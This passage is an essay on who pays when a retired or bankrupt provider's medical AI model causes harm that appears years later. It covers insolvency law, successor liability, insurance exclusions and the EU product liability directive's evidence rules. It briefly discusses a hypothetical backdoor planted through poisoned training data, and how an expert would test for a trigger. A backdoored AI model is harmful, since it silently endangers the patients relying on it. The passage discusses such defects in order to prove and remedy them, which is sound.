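Some existing schemes could take on this role. In France, a public body called ONIAM compensates people for certain serious medical accidents, including some where nobody was at fault. Britain has a closer model for slow harms. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, when the employer and its insurance records may both have disappeared. Since 2014 a scheme has paid victims who cannot trace a liable employer or its insurer, funded by a levy on today's employers' liability insurers. The levy works because employers must buy insurance, so there is an industry to charge.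 Nobody has to insure an AI model, so a government setting up a similar scheme for AI would first have to decide which companies should pay.

Under the directive, importers and representatives are liable only if the manufacturer is established outside the EU. This has an odd result when a provider goes bankrupt. A patient injured by its system may have someone in Europe to sue if the provider was American, but nobody if it was French.

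Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would instead allow courts to hold the deployer liable when the developer is insolvent, outside their jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, including for defects that no amount of care could have prevented.

A court must dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer is also a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment, unless the deployer substantially modified or deliberately misused the product. A deployer that has to pay in the developer's place can reclaim the money and its legal costs from the developer, but that right is worth very little if the developer is insolvent.

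The rule would let the patient sue a party that is nearby and probably insured. It would also encourage hospitals to ask whether a provider is likely to exist in fifteen years, and to demand a guarantee if that is doubtful. But the hospital did not train the model and may have had no way to find the fault. The bill also defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system for personal or commercial purposes, so liability could fall on a family doctor as easily as on a hospital group. Capping liability for small deployers, or requiring developers to insure before they sell, would address this better than leaving it to the court's discretion.

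Congress has not decided who should bear this risk. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern was cyberattacks by AI agents, whose harm usually appears quickly.

### What bankruptcy does to claims that nobody has discovered

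Bankruptcy gathers a company's debts at one moment and divides whatever assets are left among its creditors. That works for a supplier with an unpaid invoice, but not for someone who doesn't yet know she is ill.

American bankruptcy law defines a claim broadly enough to include rights to payment that depend on future events. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), a federal appeals court applied that definition to an injury that took decades to appear. Mary Van Brunt said that building materials she bought in 1977 from Grossman's, a chain of home improvement stores, contained asbestos. The company went through bankruptcy in 1997, and doctors diagnosed her with mesothelioma ten years later. The court held that her claim arose when she was exposed, so it existed before the bankruptcy even though she was healthy at the time.

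This did not automatically end her claim. The court said that wiping out a claim must also satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, and that a judge should consider whether the claimant had adequate notice. Someone with no symptoms has little reason to act on a newspaper advertisement. But the bankruptcy court can more easily bind people whose injuries have not yet appeared if it appoints a representative to protect them.

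The type of bankruptcy also affects an unknown victim's claim. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the company usually survives and sheds its old debts. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells what remains and divides the proceeds. Chapter 7 does not discharge a company's debts, so the victim still has a claim, but the company has no assets left to pay it.

Under English law, someone who was exposed to a harmful product before the liquidation can claim a share of the assets even if the injury has not yet appeared, but they have to know they were exposed. After the liquidator has distributed the money and the company has been dissolved, a court can restore the company so that it can be sued for personal injury. There is no fixed deadline for this, provided the injury claim itself is not out of time. The restored company will have no money, but an old insurance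 policy may still pay.

### When a buyer inherits liability

A buyer that buys a company's shares gets the whole company, including its liabilities. If it buys only the assets, such as the weights, the brand and the customer contracts, the liabilities normally stay with the seller. American courts generally make exceptions in four situations: the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is just the old company under another name, or the parties meant to cheat creditors.

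California goes further. In Ray v. Alad (1977), a man had fallen from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had gone on making the same ladders under the same name. The state's Supreme Court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had left the victim with no other remedy and partly because the buyer was benefiting from the old company's reputation. A company that bought an AI provider and kept selling its medical models under the same brand would be in a similar position, though a buyer that took on only the engineers and computers would not.

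Many states have not adopted this rule, and a bankruptcy sale can override it. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, explains that section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell assets "free and clear" of claims under certain conditions. Courts have often read this to protect buyers from claims over the seller's old products, because buyers would otherwise pay less, leaving less money for known creditors.

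A company that buys a business out of bankruptcy can still face some claims over the seller's products. General Motors sold most of its business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy. In 2014 the new company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the sale did not block certain claims from owners, because the old company had known or should have known of the defect and had not told them directly. For AI, a similar claim would depend on what the seller's records showed it knew or should have known. If the provider had ignored a report of wrong doses in 2029, a claim against the buyer could survive the sale, but a claim over a backdoor that nobody had suspected probably would not.

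A bankruptcy sale may also separate the model from the evidence. Baker Donelson notes that a company can sell only what it owns, and that the Bankruptcy Code restricts sales of personal data that would violate the seller's privacy policy. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, regulators intervened and the court appointed an ombudsman before it approved a sale of customer data. The same safeguards could mean that a company buys a medical model but no one keeps the patient conversations a claimant would need.

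### Builder.ai and Babylon

Builder.ai, a British company that used AI to help customers build apps, failed in 2025. Investors had once valued it at about $1.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) reports that the company's lenders seized most of its cash after finding that it had overstated its projected sales. Its American parent then filed for liquidation in Delaware with more than $50 million in liabilities (Zigterman, 2025, *AI Coding App Co. Hits Ch. 7 After Legal Challenges*). BusinessCloud counted more than 200 creditors.

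Builder.ai did not own the language models that wrote its code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* describes a system that sent that step to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that a bankrupt company with this kind of product has only a limited licence to use someone else's model. Builder.ai's failure therefore did not retire the models, which would have helped an investigator who needed to test them. Their survival would not necessarily have given a claimant someone to sue. The models helped write the apps but were not part of the finished apps, so a court might not regard them as components.

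In May 2025, before Builder.ai's filing, federal prosecutors in New York asked the company for information including its accounting policies and a customer list. Its general counsel told staff to preserve documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). A fraud investigation can preserve the accounts without preserving the logs that an injured user would need. The National (2025) quotes a public comment asking how customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for.

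The American filing did not start a British procedure. Two months later, around 200 former staff in Britain could not apply for state redundancy support because the company had not appointed administrators there, according to BusinessCloud. On 17 July a creditor asked the High Court in London to wind up a British company in the group, according to The Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2025). The employees knew what the company owed them and still struggled to find the right procedure in the right country. A patient who learned of an injury fifteen years later would find it much harder.

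Baker Donelson concludes that the case settled little about how courts will treat weights, datasets and AI licences, because it mainly concerned allegations of fraud. The earlier failure in Britain of Babylon, a health company with an AI symptom checker, is closer to the medical advice system. The symptom checker belonged to Babylon's technology subsidiary, which went into administration in 2023 along with its British parent. In administration, an outside insolvency specialist takes control of a company. Sifted reports that an American-owned business, eMed, bought the clinical services. According to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health UK in administration, assets sold to eMed Healthcare Ltd*, eMed acquired "certain assets" of both companies, but not GP at Hand, Babylon's service for public patients. If someone later traced an injury to the symptom checker, the sale contract would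 be the first document to look for, because under the ordinary English rule eMed would not be liable for Babylon's past mistakes unless it had agreed to take them on.

### Sharing liability by market share

Sometimes the injured person knows what type of product caused the harm but not who made it. Judith Sindell sued over DES, a drug that doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that had been linked to cancer in their daughters many years later. She said it had caused her tumour, but about 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not establish whose version her mother had taken.

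The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Sindell in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). If she sued companies that together accounted for a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. Over many similar cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

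The reasoning depends on the products being the same. DES pills followed one formula, so the risk was the same whoever made them. American courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to asbestos products, which vary in how dangerous they are. AI models differ from one another far more. A patient who had used one of three medical chatbots could not assume that all three would have recommended the same wrong dose.

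A shared source of poisoned data might come closer to the DES case, since several developers could collect the same documents from the web. If tests showed the same backdoor in all of their models, the products would share a defect, which is the similarity to DES that matters. The patient would still need surviving copies to test, and would have to decide which market to measure, since leading models gain and lose most of their sales within months.

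Market-share liability also does little about insolvency. The California court clarified in 1988 that each company owes only its own share. If the three responsible providers had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market and the largest had failed, a patient with a loss of $100,000 would recover $50,000. In a 1992 DES case, the Dutch Supreme Court held instead that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the producers that might have supplied the drug. This puts the risk of insolvency on the surviving companies, which is better for the patient but harsh on a provider with 2% of the market.

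### Asbestos trusts

Johns-Manville, a major American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of injuries that it expected to keep appearing for decades. The court appointed a lawyer to represent people who were not yet ill. Under the plan that followed, the company stayed in business and put money and shares into a trust. Anyone who fell ill later would claim from the trust instead of suing the company.

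In 1994 Congress wrote this approach into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, at least 75% of the current claimants who vote must approve, and the trust must be able to treat present and future claims in much the same way. In return, the company gets a court order that sends all future asbestos claims to the trust. The US Government Accountability Office counted 60 such trusts in 2011, which held about $37 billion in total.

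The trusts have kept money available for people who did not know in the 1980s that they would need it, but they have also run short. The Manville trust received far more claims than its founders had predicted and had to stop most payments in 1990. It paid 10% of the value of each claim from 1995, and 5% from 2001.

Copying the arrangement for AI would be difficult, partly because section 524(g) is limited to asbestos. Everyone in the Manville case also knew that asbestos caused disease and could estimate how many workers had breathed it, whereas a court has no reason to appoint a representative for the victims of a backdoor that nobody has found. The Manville trust also relied on a company that kept making money, and a failed AI start-up may have little left after its lenders have been paid. A trust is therefore more realistic for a large provider that discovers, while it is still trading,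 that one of its medical models has been recommending harmful doses. The trust could then use the request logs to count how many people had received those recommendations, giving it a better estimate than Manville had.

### Making companies set money aside

Another approach is to require the money before anything goes wrong. American operators of hazardous waste landfills have to show that they can pay to close the site and then look after it, generally for thirty years. They can use a trust fund, an insurance policy, a bank guarantee or, if they are large enough, their own balance sheet. The rule exists because a full landfill no longer earns money but can leak for decades.

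Similarly, a retired model no longer brings in revenue, while injuries from its past advice may still be developing. A regulator could require the provider of a high-risk medical model to fund a guarantee while the model is on sale and keep it in place until the longest time limit for claims has passed. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a less ambitious scheme, which the EU did not adopt. It would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance and capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million.

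It is hard to decide how large a guarantee to require. A landfill operator can estimate the cost of pumps and inspections, but nobody has decades of data on injuries from medical models. If the amount is too low, victims will not be fully compensated, and if it is too high, only the largest companies can afford to sell such systems. Regulators could begin with a modest sum per user and raise it as they collect claims data. That would not cover the worst cases, but €50,000 from a guarantee is more than a patient can expect from a dissolved company.

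### Why ordinary insurance often misses late claims

The value of an insurance policy to a late claimant depends on which event has to happen during the policy year.

| Type of policy | What must happen during the policy year | Injury in 2029, claim in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The injury | The 2029 policy applies, if someone can find it and the insurer can still pay |
| Claims-made | Somebody makes a claim against the company | Only a policy in force in 2041 can apply |

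Technology companies usually buy claims-made cover for mistakes in their professional services. Insurers find it easier to price because they know at the end of the year roughly which claims they have to pay. For a slow harm, it works only if the company keeps buying insurance until the claim arrives, which a closed company does not do. A company can buy an extension when it closes, often of up to six years. If the provider shut down in 2032 and bought a six-year extension, its cover would end in 2038, three years too soon for the patients in the invented case. Even a company that is still trading can have a gap in its cover, because many policies exclude acts before a stated date, which may move to a later date when the company changes insurer.

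An occurrence policy can still pay out after the company that bought it is gone. In England, a 2010 law lets an injured person sue an insolvent company's insurer directly, without first having the company restored if it has been dissolved. Someone still has to find the policy, which is why a rule in force from 1999 to 2008 required British employers to keep old liability insurance certificates for forty years. When an injury develops gradually, it can also be unclear which year's policy applies. Courts in asbestos cases have given different answers, including the policies from the years of exposure and those from every year between exposure and diagnosis.

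Insurers are now excluding AI from some of these policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it called an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, including cover for professional mistakes. The *Financial Times* reported that November that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own for now. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026.

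The Verisk wording matters most for late claims because general liability is often sold on an occurrence basis. A hospital or software company whose insurer adds it could lose the cover most likely to pay for an injury discovered ten or fifteen years later. Not every insurer will use the exclusions, and others now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. But a patient injured in 2029 needs a policy that covered that year, and a policy bought in 2041 cannot replace one that excluded AI at the time of the injury.

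### Does strict liability work when the damage exceeds the company's assets?

Most of the remedies above are meant to get money to the victim. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, asks instead which rule would make a developer more careful when a disaster would bankrupt it anyway. He argues for negligence over strict liability, which makes a developer pay no matter how careful it was.

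His simplest example is a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways to release a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release gives it a better chance of convincing a jury that it took reasonable care, and therefore a better chance of surviving.

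Ramakrishnan adds a second example with different levels of precaution. A disaster would cause $200 billion in damage, and the developer has $5 billion. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected damage to others | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
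| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The developer's expected cost is what it spends on the measures plus $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it. For the basic measures, that is $10 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $60 million. They are the cheapest choice for the developer, although the comprehensive measures would be much better for everyone else.

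Negligence gives developers a better incentive to take precautions, but limited assets weaken it too. If a court would excuse a developer that adopted the advanced measures, the developer would pay $50 million for them and face no liability, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if only the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, counted as reasonable care, the developer would still do better to take the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both higher levels, but on his own numbers the incentive is not large enough for the highest one.

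He also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing might save the business after a disaster. Under strict liability they can't say this, so decisions may be left to people who worry less about risk. This seems plausible, though it depends on executives taking seriously a court case that may be years away.

A more basic objection to negligence is that the victim gets nothing if the developer was careful, even if the company has plenty of money. Ramakrishnan's argument is about disasters that would bankrupt a developer, and it gives no reason to deny compensation to one patient whose injury costs €300,000. Compulsory insurance could also restore some of the incentive to be careful under strict liability, because developers with weak safety measures would pay higher premiums, as long as insurers could identify them.

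The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defends strict liability on other grounds. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that courts judging negligence consider only precautions, so a developer that took every known precaution and released a dangerous model anyway would not be liable. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, Lance v. Wyeth, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Weil has also proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse, which would make a developer pay for some of the risk of disaster while it still has money.

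Slow harms raise a problem that neither of them makes central. If a developer's managers expect the company to have been sold or dissolved before the injuries appear, they can discount ordinary claims just as they could discount a trillion-dollar one, under either rule. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that governments or independent experts need to check models before release. For late claims, money set aside in advance would address the same weakness more directly.

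### The European Parliament's dispute over new liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the directive on defective products. It would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims under national law, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October 2026 that reopened the dispute.

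Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the AI liability proposal but national governments had resisted and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover part of the problem. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the proposal's withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

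Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that a fine under the Act can punish a company but does not compensate the victim. Soares also reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative, has proposed international inspections combined with compulsory testing and liability requirements, so support for liability rules is not limited to the left.

Part of the argument is about victims who are not consumers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some members see a gap in protection for people and European businesses harmed by large developers' experiments. A business such as the clinic cannot use the product directive, but a revived liability directive could help it if national law recognised its loss.

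The 2022 proposal would have done little about insolvency, because it dealt with evidence and proof and left compulsory insurance for a review several years after the law took effect. A patient who can prove everything against a dissolved company is no better off. If the Parliament wants a new law to help people whose injuries appear late, requiring insurance or a guarantee would probably make more difference than another rule on proof.

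### Who could pay in the invented case

Suppose the provider was an American company with an authorised representative in Dublin, and had built its advice system on a larger developer's general-purpose model. It went into liquidation in 2034, and its claims-made insurance ended that year. A competitor bought its brand and newer models free of old claims.

| Possible payer | Patient with organ damage | Patient injured through the backdoor | Clinic with lost income |
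|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Liable, but has no assets | Liable only if careless, and has no assets | Possible contract claim, but no assets |
| Maker of the underlying model | Liable if its model was defective and caused the wrong doses | Possible if it was careless about its data | Probably no contract to rely on |
| Dublin representative | Liable for the provider's system | Directive claim has probably expired | Not liable under the directive |
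| Buyer of the brand | Probably protected by the sale | Probably protected, unless the provider knew of the backdoor | Probably protected by the sale |
| Clinic | Liable for its own model | Liable only for medical negligence | Bears its own loss |

The patient with organ damage has the best prospects. Some of the doses came from the clinic's own model, for which the clinic is liable as manufacturer. If those doses and the provider's earlier ones together caused a single injury, the patient could seek the whole amount from the clinic. If the representative in Dublin still exists, it would also be liable for the provider's system. The patient's lawyer would want to see the representative's insurance policies from 2029 as well as its current ones.

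The larger developer is less certain to have to pay. It is liable only if its model was defective and that defect made the advice system dangerous. If the provider introduced the wrong doses through its own further training, the developer could argue that its model was not defective. Tracing the wrong doses to their source depends on surviving weights or test answers.

The patient injured through the backdoor has far fewer options. The claim under the directive has probably expired, so this patient needs a solvent company that was careless. The larger developer could qualify if the poisoned documents had entered its training data and it had ignored a known warning. A court may well find that the clinic's doctor acted reasonably, since the system was usually right. In the United States, if the AI LEAD Act were law, the clinic could also be liable for the provider's system. In Europe, the patient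 may have to hope for a national compensation scheme.

The clinic's claim for lost income depends on its contract with the provider, which probably limited the provider's liability and may have barred customers from training their own models on its model's outputs. The liquidator will have paid out the provider's remaining money years before 2041. The clinic may therefore have to compensate the first patient in full and recover nothing. Any help from its own insurer will depend on whether the policy excludes AI.

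## Proving a defect when the model can no longer be run

Under Article 10 of the European Union's product liability directive, a claimant who has found a solvent defendant in time must still prove that the product was defective, that the damage occurred and that the defect caused it. With most products, an expert can examine the object itself or another from the same production line. Once a hosted model is retired, an outsider may have only saved conversations, and their value as evidence depends on the kind of fault.

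### What a saved answer can prove

Ku and Siddiqui distinguish a record of what a model decided from evidence of what it would have decided if the input had been different. A reliable log is enough for the first. If a clinic's log shows that the advice system recommended 50 milligrams to a patient who needed 5, nobody has to run the system again to prove that it did. But the log can't show what the system would have recommended without a particular phrase in the patient's notes, because nobody tested that at the time.

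A wrong answer is also not automatically a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court may accept that even a good medical system is occasionally wrong. It would then want to know how often this one made such mistakes, which other patients' logs can help show. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a group of devices had a potential defect, a court could treat each one as defective without proof that the claimant's own device had the fault. Everyone who uses a model version gets answers from the same weights, so a hundred similar wrong doses in other hospitals' logs would be good evidence that the version as a whole was defective.

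In the invented case, the lawyer for the patient injured through the backdoor has to prove that the system would have recommended a safe dose without the trigger. Logs of wrong answers aren't enough to prove this, but tests that somebody ran and saved while the system was in service might be. If there are no such tests and nobody can run the system again, Ku and Siddiqui think an investigator should admit that the question can't be answered, rather than quietly test a different model.

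A model's own explanation of its answer is a weak substitute for such tests. Ku and Siddiqui reprocessed data from an experiment in which Siddiqui had given 50 approve-or-decline cases to two Llama models and two GPT-OSS models, three times each, with the randomness setting at zero. In each family, the decision varied in only 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case. The wording of the stated reason varied in 40 combinations for Llama and 24 for GPT-OSS, usually while the decision stayed the same. Two wordings can express the same reason, so these counts may exaggerate the instability. Even so, a saved explanation only records text the model produced, and a court should be slow to accept it as the actual cause of the decision.

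### Whether a replacement can stand in

Putting the old question to a retired model's replacement may not show how the retired model would have answered. Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, recommends a replacement when it withdraws a model, and Siddiqui's saved answers happened to include two of these pairs, which Ku and Siddiqui compared. In one pair, Llama 3.3 70B and its recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 120B, reached different decisions in 19 of the 50 cases (38%). The older model approved 23 cases and the newer one approved 6.

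With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. Ku and Siddiqui also chose this comparison after the answers existed. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because the Llama model was limited to 120 tokens per answer, whereas GPT-OSS had 900 and did some reasoning first. In the other pair, 32 of 50 decisions changed, but the older model had approved 49 cases, so almost every refusal by the new one counted as a reversal.

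A cleaner comparison is between GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released on the same day. They ran with the same settings and still disagreed in 15 of 50 cases. Random variation between runs cannot explain a gap this large, since only 2 of the 300 answers in each family differed from the model's usual decision. If two models released together disagree this often, a successor's output is poor evidence of what a retired model would have produced for a particular patient.

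*Auditing a Moving Target* gives a reason not to dismiss replacement models altogether. In its experiment, models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups and how much. Each test used the same pitch and varied only the founders' names and universities. Over 13 months and 248,400 requests, founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs of a model. In the last round, six models assessed six different pitches, and the effect appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from one model.

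The successors of retired models showed this bias too, but its size changed, and in one case it affected whether to invest rather than how much. The one model still available under its 2025 name showed about four-fifths of its original bias. The study's explanation is that a whole class of models can share some properties, for instance because developers train them on similar data, while other flaws are specific to one model.

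These results are compatible with Ku and Siddiqui's, because two models can share an average tendency and still give different answers in many individual cases. A successor could help show that a retired model probably had a certain tendency. For example, an error in a dosing table that many developers had trained on might appear in several current models, but a backdoor in one provider's training data probably would not.

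A successor that gets the dose right does not prove that the old version was defective. Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one, including an update, came later.

Published tests of the retired version itself are usually better evidence. If a medical journal reported in 2029 how often a named version recommended unsafe doses, part of the evidence already exists. Wolfrath and colleagues surveyed medical papers and found that many cite short-lived models, with a median of 538 days between publication and the model's retirement. About a third of the 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after it was retired. A lawyer in 2041 could therefore cite such a paper but not repeat its tests.

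These papers are also less useful when they name the model vaguely. Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers that named only "Claude" or "ChatGPT" because they could not match those names to a single model. They want journals to require the exact version, much as clinical studies must report a drug's lot number. They also recommend using open-weight models with archived weights for work that others may need to repeat years later.

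### How many runs are enough

Suppose a copy of the retired system turns up on an old disk and an expert can run it again. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may answer the same question with a safe dose on one run and a dangerous dose on another. If the fault has probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 50 runs on average, the expert would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

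| How often the fault appears | Chance that 30 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 55% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 29,956 |

The same arithmetic limits what a provider can prove with a test that finds no faults. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that after 30 runs without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 11.35%, the upper end of a standard 95% Wilson interval. A company's expert who asked the question 30 times and always got a safe answer would therefore not have ruled out a danger to one patient in ten. When no faults appear in *n* runs, the upper end is about 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), so it takes 157 runs to bring it below 2.4%.

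These figures assume that the runs are independent and concern the same question. A hosted service might reuse a stored answer, in which case a hundred repetitions count as only one run. Combining results from different questions can also mislead, since a fault might affect half the answers about one drug and none about any other.

If the defect is a backdoor, the chance *p* that a run reveals it can be zero without the trigger, so no number of runs is enough until the expert has a candidate trigger to try.

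With a candidate, the expert can run each case with and without the trigger, keeping everything else the same. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, 15 give a wrong answer only with the trigger and 3 only without it. By McNemar's test, a standard test for such pairs, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Ku and Siddiqui add that the expert should set the rules before seeing the results, keep every raw answer and decide in advance how large a difference would matter in practice. If the test finds no clear difference, they would call the result inconclusive, not proof that the trigger has no effect.

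### Getting evidence from the provider

The provider usually has far more evidence than the patient. Under Article 9 of the directive, a person who has sued can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by letting only a few people see them.

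The directive does not define plausibility, but a 2026 ruling on a similar rule in competition law suggests how courts might interpret it. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the standard for accessing evidence in competition damages cases*, the Court of Justice held that an official finding of certain competition breaches was not enough by itself. Claimants also had to make harm and causation plausible from the facts and evidence reasonably available to them. If courts apply the same approach here, a regulator's finding that a medical model was unsafe would help a patient, but the patient would still need evidence linking the model to the injury, such as a medical file showing the wrong dose.

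Defendants may have to create new documents as well as hand over existing ones. The directive's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, says that evidence includes documents a defendant creates by compiling or classifying the material it has. A court could therefore order a provider to tabulate every dose its system recommended to kidney patients. It is less clear whether a court could use this rule to make the provider run an old model on new questions, since those answers do not exist yet. An examination by a court-appointed expert, where national law allows one, might be a better route.

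Article 10 then makes proof easier in several situations.

| What the claimant or court establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | A provider refuses to hand over its logs |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | A system had no means of logging although the law required it |
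| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product was defective | A system recommends a thousand times the normal dose |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | An overdose followed by the kind of organ damage it usually causes |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | A complex model whose workings nobody outside the company can explain |

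The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The last presumption is the most useful for AI, and the preamble mentions machine learning as one kind of complexity that can justify it. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove this or explain how the model works. The claimant must still show that the model was likely to be defective or, if causation is what is hard to prove, that the defect was a likely cause of the harm.

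The presumption may help claimants more in some countries than in others. According to the preamble, national law often demands a high degree of probability, and where it does, the "likely" standard makes a claim easier to prove. In Ireland, a civil claimant already needs to show only that something is more likely than not, so the presumption might add little.

Circumstantial evidence can sometimes show that a defect is likely. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus. Such evidence could include symptoms soon after the injection, no family history of the disease and many similar reports. The court did not allow a fixed rule that such facts always prove the case. A comparable argument about a medical model might rely on several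 hospitals recording the same unusual dose while one version was in service.

### When the provider deleted the model before anyone claimed

Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that destroyed its weights in 2031, when nobody had complained, has no weights to disclose in 2041. On an ordinary reading, it has not failed to comply with Article 9, so the court does not have to presume a defect. Articles 9 and 10 do not require a company to keep evidence in case somebody sues. The preamble leaves to national law the sanctions for breaking a disclosure order and the rules on evidence held by third parties.

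One could argue that this defeats the purpose of the presumption, because a company that destroys evidence would be better off than one that keeps it and refuses to hand it over. A court might accept that argument if the provider deleted the model after learning of a claim. The argument is weaker if the deletion was routine and happened years earlier, because the presumption is meant to encourage companies to obey disclosure orders, and no order existed then.

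National law may fill some of the gap. German courts, for instance, can ease a claimant's burden of proof when the opponent is at fault for destroying evidence. A provider would be at fault, for example, if it deleted a model after several hospitals had reported wrong doses.

The excessive-difficulty presumption probably works better when the weights were deleted innocently, because it does not depend on blame. The missing weights are a strong argument that proof has become excessively difficult, and the patient with organ damage could combine that argument with the medical file and other hospitals' logs. The presumption is much less useful to the second patient, even if a court found the claim to be in time, because without the model or saved tests it may be impossible to show that a backdoor was likely.

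Deleting the model also carries a risk for the provider. Once a court presumes a defect, the provider has to disprove it, and a working copy of the model could be the best way to do so. With a copy, the provider could run the patient's question several hundred times and perhaps show that the model almost always gave a safe dose. Without one, it may have only its release tests, which may not have covered patients like this one.

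### American rules on lost evidence

American courts require a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal court can do if electronic information is lost after that point. The rule applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the claimant, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the claimant tell the jury about the loss.

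An adverse inference, meaning a conclusion that the missing evidence would have counted against the company, requires the judge to find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The same finding can justify ending the case in the claimant's favour. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Before the current version of the rule took effect in 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence.

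| What the provider did | EU directive | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the model but refuses to disclose it | Defect presumed | Court can order disclosure and punish disobedience |
| Deleted it after the lawsuit began | Defect arguably presumed, and national sanctions may apply | Rule 37(e) applies, with an adverse inference if there was intent |
| Deleted it after serious complaints but before any lawsuit | No express rule, so national law matters | Rule 37(e) applies if a lawsuit was reasonably foreseeable |
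| Deleted it routinely, with no sign of trouble | No presumption from the deletion, but proof may be excessively difficult | Normally no sanction |

The bottom row will often apply to slow harms. A provider that retires and deletes a model in good faith, years before anyone falls ill, has done nothing wrong under either system. The European claimant is then better off, because the directive lets a court take the difficulty of proof into account even when nobody is to blame for it.

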